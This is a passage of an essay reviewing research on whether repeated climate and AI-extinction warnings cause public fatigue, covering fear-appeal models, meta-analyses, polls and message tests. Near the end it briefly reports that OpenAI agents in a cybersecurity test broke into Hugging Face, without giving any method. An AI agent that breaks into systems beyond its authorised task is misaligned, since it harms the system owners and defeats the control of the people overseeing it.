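Labarre and Felonneau (2022), in *Environmental threat in France*, tested the backlash directly by showing students videos warning that climate change would force France, or the students themselves, to change. In two experiments with nearly 150 students each, the videos did not significantly increase denial. In the first, where the threat was to the French system, they did not significantly increase system justification either. The students were mostly young left-leaning women, and the researchers did not check whether the videos made them feel threatened, so a backlash among conservatives remains possible. Politics may also matter more than belief in a just world. Leka and Furnham (2024), in *Correlates of climate change skepticism*, measured both in 502 European adults and found that political ideology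 was the most consistent predictor of scepticism.

One large experiment comes closer to testing repetition. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* told some of its 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and told others that scientists also agree it is a crisis. Both messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them. Repetition may have weakened the messages, or familiar audiences may have had fewer mistaken beliefs left to correct. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference.

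Even a message that puts off sceptics can be useful. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund told Kaplan that strong messages help to activate people who already agree, and that a similar advertisement featuring a child was meant for Congress, not the general public. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a test across 63 countries, found that "doom and gloom" messages increased people's willingness to share climate information more than any of the ten alternatives.

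### Stoknes and the fatigue of repetition

Per Espen Stoknes, a Norwegian psychologist, stated the thesis more literally in a 2015 book, *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming*, and in a 2017 TED talk. He calls it a paradox that public concern in many rich countries did not grow as the scientific evidence strengthened after the late 1980s. He blames five barriers, which he calls distance, doom, dissonance (the discomfort of knowing one thing and doing another), denial and identity.

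Doom is the barrier that involves fatigue. Stoknes argues that people feel afraid at first, then want to avoid the subject, and grow numb to it after enough repetition. Unlike Nordhaus and Shellenberger, he makes the number of warnings part of the explanation. But he has little evidence that the number matters. In the talk he said that more than 80% of news articles on the climate still used a disaster framing, but that figure doesn't measure how readers respond. The rival explanations for 2009 also apply to the flat trend in concern, and surveys of climate news avoidance found that worry did not drive people away.

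Stoknes has better evidence for some of his remedies, such as using social norms. When American energy companies sent households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', the households cut their use by about 2% on average. This shows that a message without doom can change behaviour, but not that messages of doom had stopped working. The remedy is also hard to apply to AI, because households can cut their own electricity use but have no comparable control over what a laboratory trains.

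### Climate opinion since 2010

Americans' belief in global warming and worry about it both fell around 2010 and then recovered, which would not be expected if warnings had permanently worn people out. ISHN's *Attitudes shifting on global warming evidence* reported that 63% saw solid evidence of warming, up from 57% in a Pew survey two years earlier. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, belief that global warming is happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in early 2010, but was back above 70% by the end of the decade and has stayed near that level. The share who told Gallup they worry about it "a great deal" dropped to 25% in 2011, reached 45% in 2017, and mostly stayed between 40% and 46% from then until 2025.

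The warnings continued in those years. In the autumn of 2018, the United Nations' climate panel published its report on 1.5 degrees of warming, Greta Thunberg's school strike was spreading, and the British group Extinction Rebellion began blocking roads. Gallup's measure of worry had already risen by then, and it did not collapse or rise much further as the warnings grew louder.

This recovery refutes the strongest version of the thesis, in which people have a limited capacity for alarm and eventually use it up. It also fits the recession explanation, since worry returned as unemployment fell. Weaker versions of the thesis are still possible. Worry might have risen further if campaigners had been less gloomy, and polls can't measure what people would have thought then. Most of the gain came from Democrats, while Republicans remained far less worried, as we would expect if alarming messages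 divide the parties. But Democrats have been at least as exposed to the warnings and trust them more, so if repeated warnings caused fatigue, Democrats should have been the most tired.

The low priority Americans give climate change has outlasted the disbelief. Climate change ranked last of 20 issues when Pew asked Americans about their priorities in January 2009, and it was still near the bottom in 2024. Fatigue is a poor explanation for this low ranking, since it was there before, during and after the fall in belief.

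### What carries over to AI

Nordhaus and Shellenberger thought that apocalyptic threats are hard to accept when they are far off, difficult to picture, and caused by everyday activities rather than a hostile outsider. AI extinction fits that description only partly.

Human extinction from AI is at least as hard to picture as climate change. Heatwaves and floods give people some idea of a warmer world, but nobody has seen an AI system take control from humans, and the early signs that worry researchers mostly appear in laboratory tests. Campaigners therefore can't count on events to make the danger vivid, as hot summers might for climate change. But people who warn about AI often speak of years or decades rather than the end of the century, which makes the danger feel closer.

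Everyday use also differs from the climate case, because people who use a chatbot contribute to the danger only indirectly, by helping to pay for the next model. They may still resist the idea that a tool they like could be deadly. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent AI users were more worried about extinction than non-users, so familiarity doesn't necessarily lead to denial.

System justification might even help AI campaigners. Cutting emissions meant changing how people already lived, whereas slowing AI would protect existing jobs and institutions from a change most people never asked for. Someone attached to the present order therefore has a reason to support a slowdown. This advantage would shrink as people came to depend on AI at work, and it may never have applied to those who see rapid innovation, or winning a race with China, as part of the order they want to defend.

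AI also has clearer antagonists than climate change. In 2009 the only ones Nordhaus and Shellenberger could find for climate were coal executives, who were "just in it for a buck". A few famous companies build the most advanced AI, and residents can protest outside a data centre. But several of those companies' leaders have signed extinction warnings themselves, which invites the suspicion that the warnings are marketing. About a quarter of Americans held that view in September 2026.

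The speed of change in AI could reduce fatigue or increase distrust. New models appear every few months, so a warning about AI can contain something its audience hasn't heard, whereas climate campaigners had to describe a process that looks much the same from one year to the next. But people can also see when a short-term forecast turns out to be wrong. If someone predicts a catastrophe by 2030 and it doesn't happen, they will have to explain why in 2031. Most people who hear a forecast for 2100 won't live long enough to see whether it was right.

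Partisanship is the largest difference so far between climate and AI. In August 2006, three years before the essay, 91% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans saw solid evidence of warming, and by October 2009 the figures were 75% and 35%. In Politico's poll of September 2026, Harris and Trump voters were ten points apart on the risk of AI destroying humanity. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap over AI is much narrower. It may widen, since concern has risen among liberals but not among conservatives.

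If Moynihan and colleagues are right, the gap between the parties could widen quickly once Congress debates a costly AI law backed by only one of them. Some opponents of the law would start telling pollsters that the danger isn't real, and the national average for concern would fall, just as it would if the public were tired of warnings. A drop mostly within the party opposed to the law would suggest politics rather than fatigue.

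## Combining a threat with something people can do

In the best-known experiments on climate backlash, people may have reacted more to the lack of a solution than to the dire message. Researchers who study fear appeals (messages that describe a danger to change people's attitudes or behaviour) have examined this possibility for decades, mostly with warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Their most influential theory predicts when frightened people will act and when they will turn away.

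### The extended parallel process model

The psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach argued in 1953 that anxiety can make people defend themselves against a warning. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they identified. People may stop paying attention, become aggressive towards the speaker, or avoid the message by forgetting it, playing down the threat or losing interest in the topic. Losing interest looks just like fatigue, but Janis and Feshbach attributed it to anxiety, not repetition.

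Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why a warning can move one person to act and make another look away. In the model, a listener first judges the threat's severity (how bad the outcome would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they feel little fear and give the message no more thought.

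If the threat seems serious, people become afraid and then ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they answer yes to both, they try to control the danger, perhaps by looking for more information or booking a vaccination. If they answer no to either, they are still afraid but see no way to reduce the danger, so they control the fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives avoiding, rejecting and minimising the message as examples of fear control. Another example, from *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*, is a driver who feels better after deciding that they can text safely, though they are in as much danger as before.

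The model therefore predicts that a strong threat with no remedy will make people avoid the subject. A stronger threat makes them avoid it more, because they have more fear to get rid of and still can't reduce the danger. Adding a believable remedy to the same frightening message should lead them to act.

Witte and colleagues later turned the model into a questionnaire, which they score by subtracting a person's perceived threat from their perceived efficacy. As a simplified example, suppose someone rates the threat from AI at 6 out of 7 and their ability to do anything useful about it at 2. Their score is −4, which predicts fear control. If a campaigner raised the second rating to 7 by convincing them that an action would work, the score would be +1, and the model would predict action even though the person was just as worried.

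On this model, extinction warnings are especially likely to drive people away, because nothing is more severe than extinction and most listeners can do little to prevent it.

### Evidence that fear appeals work

Researchers have tested the model mainly through meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that behaviour changed most when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message. People responded most defensively when a strong fear appeal came with a low-efficacy message. Both results fit the model, though Witte had also developed it.

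*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a later and larger analysis, gives less reason to worry about frightening people. It combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 of a standard deviation in the recommended direction. This means the average person who saw one was closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

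| Type of message | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Stressing severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
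| Stressing severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |

Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one, but both kinds worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, recommended action or audience for which fear backfired on average. They also found no clear difference between high and moderate fear in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, so making a fairly frightening message more frightening seems not to make it more effective.

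Messages that stressed only severity changed people's intentions but may not have changed their behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63), though the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, few people need convincing that extinction would be bad. They are more likely to doubt that it will happen, and adding horrifying detail to a warning doesn't address that doubt.

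The finding of no backfire is an average, which can hide exceptions. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one such exception, an experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to promote vaccination. The pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

More importantly for the fatigue claim, Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count avoidance as an outcome. Their meta-analysis would count a smoker as a success if they watched a frightening film and said they intended to quit, even if they changed the channel the next time it came on. Most of the studies could not have detected the change of channel, because participants in 194 of the 244 samples with a recorded delay answered the questions on the same day. Most of the trials also used a single exposure, and Tannenbaum and colleagues label only four samples as having had more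 than one. Their analysis is therefore good evidence about the effect of a first warning, but very weak evidence about the effect of repeated warnings.

### Why another meta-analysis disagrees

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a much less favourable conclusion two years earlier in *Threatening communication*. They found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and the effect was then 0.31 of a standard deviation. When efficacy was low, the estimated effect of threat was negative, though just short of statistical significance. They recommend using threatening messages only if a pilot study shows the campaign increases efficacy.

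The two teams disagree partly because they counted different studies. Peters and colleagues accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. This is the right design for testing Witte's model, but only six studies met the standard. Tannenbaum and colleagues also included experiments that never varied efficacy, and checked whether each message contained an efficacy statement. Their figures of 0.43 and 0.21 therefore come largely from different studies, with different topics and audiences, so efficacy may not be the only cause of the gap.

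They also measured different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes and intentions together with behaviour, which is harder to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

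A third reason is that a message with no remedy doesn't necessarily make people feel helpless. A driver who sees film of a crash already knows how to slow down. But in experiments that vary efficacy, researchers often create the low-efficacy message by casting doubt on the remedy. In one, they told readers that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom, which would give anyone who believed it good reason to feel helpless.

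Experiments differ on whether stronger threats work when efficacy is low. In a 2009 study by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, included in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, stronger threats had no effect on smokers' intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). Each comparison included nearly 280 people. But in a 1966 study by Godwin Chu in Taiwan, with about 240 people in each comparison, stronger threats worked at every level of efficacy, with an effect of 0.36 at the lowest level and 1.71 at the highest. In both studies, people responded best to threat and efficacy together.

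Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tried to settle the matter by separating messages that leave out efficacy from messages that deny it. They pooled 158 comparisons, covering 19,736 participants, and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Their analysis is not an independent check on the 2015 one, because Albarracín worked on both and the two include some of the same studies.

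| What the message tells people | Average effect of fear |
|---|---|
| The action works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether the action works | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 0.23 |
| They can carry out the action | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether they can carry it out | 0.31 |
| The action is difficult | 0.09 |

Fear appeals were more effective when they gave evidence that the recommended action worked, but telling people that they could carry it out made no difference. Even messages that cast doubt on the action did not backfire on average. The estimated effect for difficult actions comes from only ten comparisons, and the true effect could be zero.

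This suggests that a campaigner should spend more words on why an action would work than on how easy it is. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied response efficacy and self-efficacy separately. Reassuring people that they could act may also have failed to help because many of the recommended actions were already easy. If so, it might still help with harder ones.

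An efficacy statement also has to be convincing. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment in which about 370 people read articles that combined high or low threat with high or low efficacy. The high-efficacy article made readers more confident that they could follow the measures, but no more convinced that the measures worked. The more threatening article raised their sense of threat slightly but did not change their intentions to follow the measures. The researchers ran the study during the pandemic, when people had already heard a great deal about the virus, so one more article may have added little.

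Evidence from health messages may overstate how much fear can help AI campaigners. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection concerned health, and a vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else is vaccinated. Messages about the environment or society are more like extinction warnings, because one person's action seldom decides the outcome. Their average effect on intentions and behaviour was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for a similar group of studies. Both figures rest on few samples.

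### Fear and hope in climate experiments

In 2009 Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported that dramatic images of climate change made the problem seem important to British participants but left them feeling unable to do anything about it. Images of practical measures, such as saving energy at home, made people feel more capable but made the problem seem less important. In the terms of Witte's model, the threat and the remedy were in separate images. The researchers worked with small groups and studied feelings rather than actions, so they didn't show that the dramatic images made anyone do less.

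Hope can also reduce motivation. In a 2016 paper, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding compared an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions with a pessimistic one. People who read the optimistic message saw less risk, felt less distress and were less motivated to reduce emissions. They had learned that the problem was shrinking, which lowered the threat without giving them anything to do. A message like "Companies are making great progress on AI safety" might have the same effect. Campaigners who want people to act need them to hope that their actions will help, and people can hope for that while still thinking the danger is serious.

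The tone of a message may matter less than either side in this debate assumes. In a 2021 experiment, Joshua Ettinger and colleagues showed Americans hopeful or fearful climate videos, and the type of video made little difference to how viewers judged the risk or what they intended to do.

In the 63-country test led by Madalina Vlasceanu, gloomy messages did the most to encourage sharing. Participants could also plant real trees by completing a tedious number-checking task, but none of the 11 approaches tested, including the gloomy message, increased the number of trees. Sharing a post takes a few seconds, so fear may be enough to make people share but not enough to make them work. A campaigner who judged a frightening video by its shares would probably overestimate how many viewers would do anything harder.

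In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) report a trial of whether a more personal message would help. American parents read about two possible versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. Some read a factual report, and others read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of their own child. The parents who got letters from "their child" had given the child's name, age and location and chosen a picture to represent the child.

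The final sample contained 1,654 parents. Both kinds of letter made them feel more empathy for people living in 2050. But compared with the report, the letters changed support for a package of climate policies by no more than 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Parents who had read letters were three or four percentage points more likely to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, a difference that could easily be chance. Letters from their own child worked no better than letters from a stranger.

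The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating. If it replicates, it would help explain the lack of action, since parents who thought the good future unlikely also tended to support the policies less. A vivid description of a better world can make readers notice how far away it is. By contrast, asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation was one of the best ways to increase policy support in the 63-country test. Writing may work better than reading because writers must come up with their own reasons to act.

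Powdthavee and colleagues planned equal groups but kept only parents who had read about both futures, which left 659 with the report, 515 with the stranger's letters and 480 with the child's. More parents seem to have dropped out when they were given letters, which may be a sign of disengagement. The letters may have upset or bored them, or entering a child's details may have been a nuisance. The parents who remained in each group may therefore have differed from the start, which weakens the comparison between groups.

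### What one person can do about AI

Witte's model works best when one action, such as getting vaccinated, protects the person who takes it. Individuals can't protect themselves from AI extinction this way. They can only try to influence companies and governments, so response efficacy depends on a chain of events outside their control.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that enough people will contact Congress, a 20% chance that Congress will respond by passing a strong law, and a 30% chance that the law would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance that the campaign will work. Telling this person that a phone call takes two minutes changes none of these numbers. If the campaigner raised the 20% to 40% by showing that Congress had passed similar laws under public pressure, the total would double to 6%. The listener's own call would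 still be a tiny part of the campaign, so they would also need to believe that other people were calling. Psychologists use the term collective efficacy for the belief that a group can succeed by acting together.

Nobody appears to have tested the most common AI remedies against each other, so the ratings below are judgements based on the research above.

| Action | Self-efficacy | Response efficacy | Evidence that could raise response efficacy |
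|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting a legislator | High, because it takes minutes and people need do it only once | Moderate for influencing a vote, lower for preventing extinction, since a national law may not bind companies abroad | Cases in which legislators changed position after hearing from constituents |
| Backing a treaty | High for signing a petition, very low for influencing negotiations | Potentially large, because a treaty could cover rival countries, but only if governments agree and can detect cheating | Earlier arms treaties that worked, and a credible way to check compliance |
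| Joining a group | Lower, because it takes time and repeated effort | Depends on the group, though members acting together can do more than the same people acting alone | The group's past successes, and what members did to bring them about |

Contacting a legislator is probably the best first action for a warning to request. It is a one-time action, and fear appeals had twice as much effect on one-time actions as on repeated ones. People can also see whether the legislator replies or votes as they asked. Congress's quick response to Jacob Coxon's resignation is imperfect evidence that contacting legislators works, because members were reacting to a very popular post and not necessarily to letters from voters.

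A treaty addresses a common objection to national laws, that a company in another country will build the dangerous system instead. But to think a petition for a treaty will work, people have to believe in a much longer chain of events. Joining a group is the hardest of the three requests for someone who has just heard their first warning. It may suit people who have already written to a legislator and want to do more, particularly if other members can show them what their efforts have achieved.

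Campaigners also have to be honest about how much an action can achieve. If someone predicts human extinction and then promises that one phone call will prevent it, listeners may stop trusting both claims. It would be more accurate to say that calls can influence a particular vote and that the proposed law would reduce one part of the risk.

### One warning in four versions

The warnings below are invented, including the bill and the calls. A real campaigner would need true details, because the high-efficacy versions depend on evidence that calling works.

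| Version | Warning | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| High threat, high efficacy | "AI could kill everyone, including your family, within ten years. Congress votes next month on a bill to reduce that risk. Your representative switched sides on a similar bill after 300 calls. Calling takes two minutes, and here is the number." | The listener is afraid, believes a call could help, and makes one |
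| High threat, low efficacy | "AI could kill everyone, including your family, within ten years. The companies are racing each other, and nobody knows how to stop them." | The listener is afraid and controls the fear by avoiding the subject, dismissing the warning or joking about it |
| Low threat, high efficacy | "AI might cause problems for some people one day. Congress votes next month on a bill to reduce that risk. Your representative switched sides on a similar bill after 300 calls. Calling takes two minutes, and here is the number." | The listener knows what to do but sees little reason to bother |
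| Low threat, low efficacy | "AI might cause problems for some people one day. The companies are racing each other, and nobody knows how to stop them." | The listener shrugs and forgets it, with no fear to avoid |

Many real warnings fall between these versions because they describe a severe threat and don't mention a remedy. A news report might give a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction and then move on to another topic. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that even this should have a small positive effect. But leaving out the remedy may do more harm in an AI warning than in a health campaign, because few people know what to do about AI, while most already know what to do about smoking.

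Someone who believes extinction is a real possibility can't honestly play down the threat just to make a warning less upsetting. They can almost always improve what the warning says people can do, though, and the experiments support doing that more than softening the danger.

A researcher could test the model's predictions by sending each version to 500 people and counting the calls. Call counts alone would not be enough to detect avoidance, because hardly anyone in either low-efficacy group is likely to call, whether from fear or indifference. The researcher could therefore offer everyone a choice of articles a week later, one of them about AI. If 75 people in the high-threat, low-efficacy group chose that article, compared with 125 in the low-threat, low-efficacy group, the frightening version would seem to have driven people away. If the numbers were about equal, the warning may have failed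 to prompt calls, but there would be no sign of avoidance.

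## Choosing which AI harms to talk about

Campaigners who have found a believable remedy still have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about proximate harms, which people can picture in their own lives, such as losing a job or a chatbot hurting a child. Extinction came last in two large tests that compared messages about AI, and some campaigners conclude that they should stop leading with it. But people who read about extinction tend to become more concerned, so its low rank doesn't show that extinction warnings make people disengage.

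### Ranking 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the American test on 20 and 21 October 2025. They surveyed 1,063 people to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

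Researchers call this best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It makes people choose between messages, whereas many people give every message a high mark when they rate them one at a time.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. With 1,063 people, 15 questions and four messages per question, each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,543 times. If people picked one extinction message as best 700 times and as worst 1,100 times, its score would be (700 − 1,100) / 3,543, or −0.11.

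A message with a negative score may still have made people keener to act. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores average zero across the set, and some of the 18 messages will fall below zero even if every one has that effect. For example, four appeals might persuade 40, 35, 30 and 25 people out of 100 to sign a petition. People who judged them accurately would always name the last one as worst, although it would win 25 signatures. If the campaigner replaced the other three with even weaker appeals, people would name that same message as best, although it would be no more persuasive than before.

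| Theme | Overall result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | Especially strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | Especially strong among women and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Did best among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often "worst" than "best" | Did best among people aged 25 to 34 |
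| Mental health | More often "worst" than "best" | People aged 35 to 44 were more receptive |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | Last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24 |

Three messages per theme is a small sample. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better extinction message might also have scored higher, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

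People may also be wrong about what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message about jobs could therefore do best in a comparison of messages and still produce few calls to Congress.

The ranking is even weaker evidence of fatigue, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not compare people who had heard many warnings with people who had heard few. Adults under 30 hear more about AI than older people do, yet the youngest group ranked extinction higher than most other age groups did. Fatigue would produce the opposite pattern, although young people also differ from older people in many other ways.

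Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and they argue for the strategy that their results support. Someone without a stake in that strategy should repeat the test. The results are also dated, because the fieldwork took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and almost a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Extinction may have seemed more abstract then than it does now.

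### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who favours leading with immediate harms, describes the results. After participants had read about AI harms, the researchers measured their willingness to act and converted the answers to an index, on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

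Extinction came last again, in a different country and with a different method, which makes Trippenbach and colleagues' result more believable. But jobs did much less well in Britain than in the United States, and the British winner was not among the six American themes, so the American test couldn't show how it would have done there. The index scores mean that extinction had a seventh of the effect of environmental harm only if a score of zero means no effect.

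Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. That may be why data centres provoke so much protest, since residents can be angry with a particular company about a particular building. Extinction warnings mostly make people afraid. However, people who are already inclined to act may get angry more easily, so making an audience angry might not make it act.

The ranking may not last long either. In the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked, many more participants wrote angrily about child safety. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), based partly on a survey of 2,004 British adults, concluded that safety had overtaken jobs as the main worry about AI. People can worry about "safety" without thinking of extinction. But a campaigner who chose to talk about jobs because of a test from the previous autumn might already have been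 behind public opinion.

The essay also argues that extinction warnings don't work by comparing PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania, which more than 1,800 people signed. This is weak evidence, because signing a petition takes much less time than going to a march. The residents also needed to stop only one building to win outright, and they succeeded.

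Another claim is that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, which would be striking evidence of fatigue. But Trippenbach and colleagues, also writing from Seismic, describe that concern as steady at around 60% in various polls. Different questions might explain the conflict, but until someone resolves it, it would be premature to cite the fall as proof that warnings have worn people out.

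### How people respond to reading about extinction

Some critics think extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

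The table shows how much higher or lower people who saw the existential headlines scored than people who saw none. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many comparisons they made.

| What people rated | Experiment 1 (3,000 people) | Experiment 2 (3,000 people) | Experiment 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
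| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point on the five-point scale while nobody else changes. The rise is modest, but the headlines took very little time to read. On a ten-point version of the same question, the rise was too uncertain to rule out chance.

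The best evidence that extinction headlines distract people from present harms is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found a slight rise instead, so the fall was probably due to chance. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the findings as support for the idea that worries about AI generally reinforce each other. The first experiment found some extra concern about present harms, but the third did not confirm it. The safer conclusion is that extinction headlines left concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

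Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. This helps reconcile the experiments with the rankings, because people can find extinction less pressing than other harms and still worry about it more than they did before reading about it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* To check that one reading session could change views at all, they gave a "Doomsday" group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. The 97 Americans in this group who passed a reading test rated AI's effect on society as clearly worse afterwards. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times as likely if ratings had changed as if they had not.

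They also had less faith in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37 to one. If that result is right, it matters to campaigners for mandatory tests, because a frightening article might persuade readers both that AI is dangerous and that testing won't work. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so harder questions in the second survey could have produced some of the drop. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

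The answers about humans losing control of AI were inconclusive. The articles may have made people gloomier about AI in general without persuading them that humans could lose control of it, which is the route to extinction that campaigners care about most.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 gave people much more time with the argument. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 people surveyed before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI causes extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

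The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in large jumps. The mean rose by about six points. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

The participants had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the speaker helped write the study. Some may have raised their estimates of the risk because they had just heard him argue that it was high. Others may have been unpersuaded and left before completing the second survey. The result shows that a long, detailed extinction warning can raise an interested audience's estimates, at least on the same evening, but it doesn't show how the wider public would respond.

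The differences within the audience are more relevant to fatigue. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, compared with seven of the 32 who had heard a great deal and none of the ten self-described experts. The more familiar people had probably made up their minds already and heard little that was new. Weariness is a less likely explanation. Familiarity had not made people doubt the danger, since the familiar and unfamiliar groups gave similar estimates before the talk, and anyone truly tired of the subject would have stayed at home.

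### Earlier tests, and how long the effects last

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, began testing such messages on American and Dutch audiences in 2023. In a later pilot study, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article on superintelligence based on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it without being able to tell who is trustworthy. Afterwards, 52% of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. A good explanation may persuade people who would dismiss an estimate of the odds alone.

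Asking people about AI straight after they have read about it can exaggerate the effect, because they may guess what the researcher hopes to hear. An open question reveals less about the researcher's aim. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without suggesting any answers. A researcher could ask the same question some weeks after an experiment and count how many people named AI.

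Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured the effect of a single session, and none of them tested whether it lasted. Suppose a warning raises people's concern by ten points on the day but by only two points a month later. They have mostly forgotten it, but they are not necessarily tired of it. To detect fatigue, the researcher would have to warn them again. If the second warning raised their concern by another ten points, they would still be responsive. If it raised their concern by three points but newcomers' concern by ten, they might be fatigued, or they might already have known the argument, as the Harvard explanation suggests.

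### Using a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The research company Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part.

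The first script, in late July, began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced that argument with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. They stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

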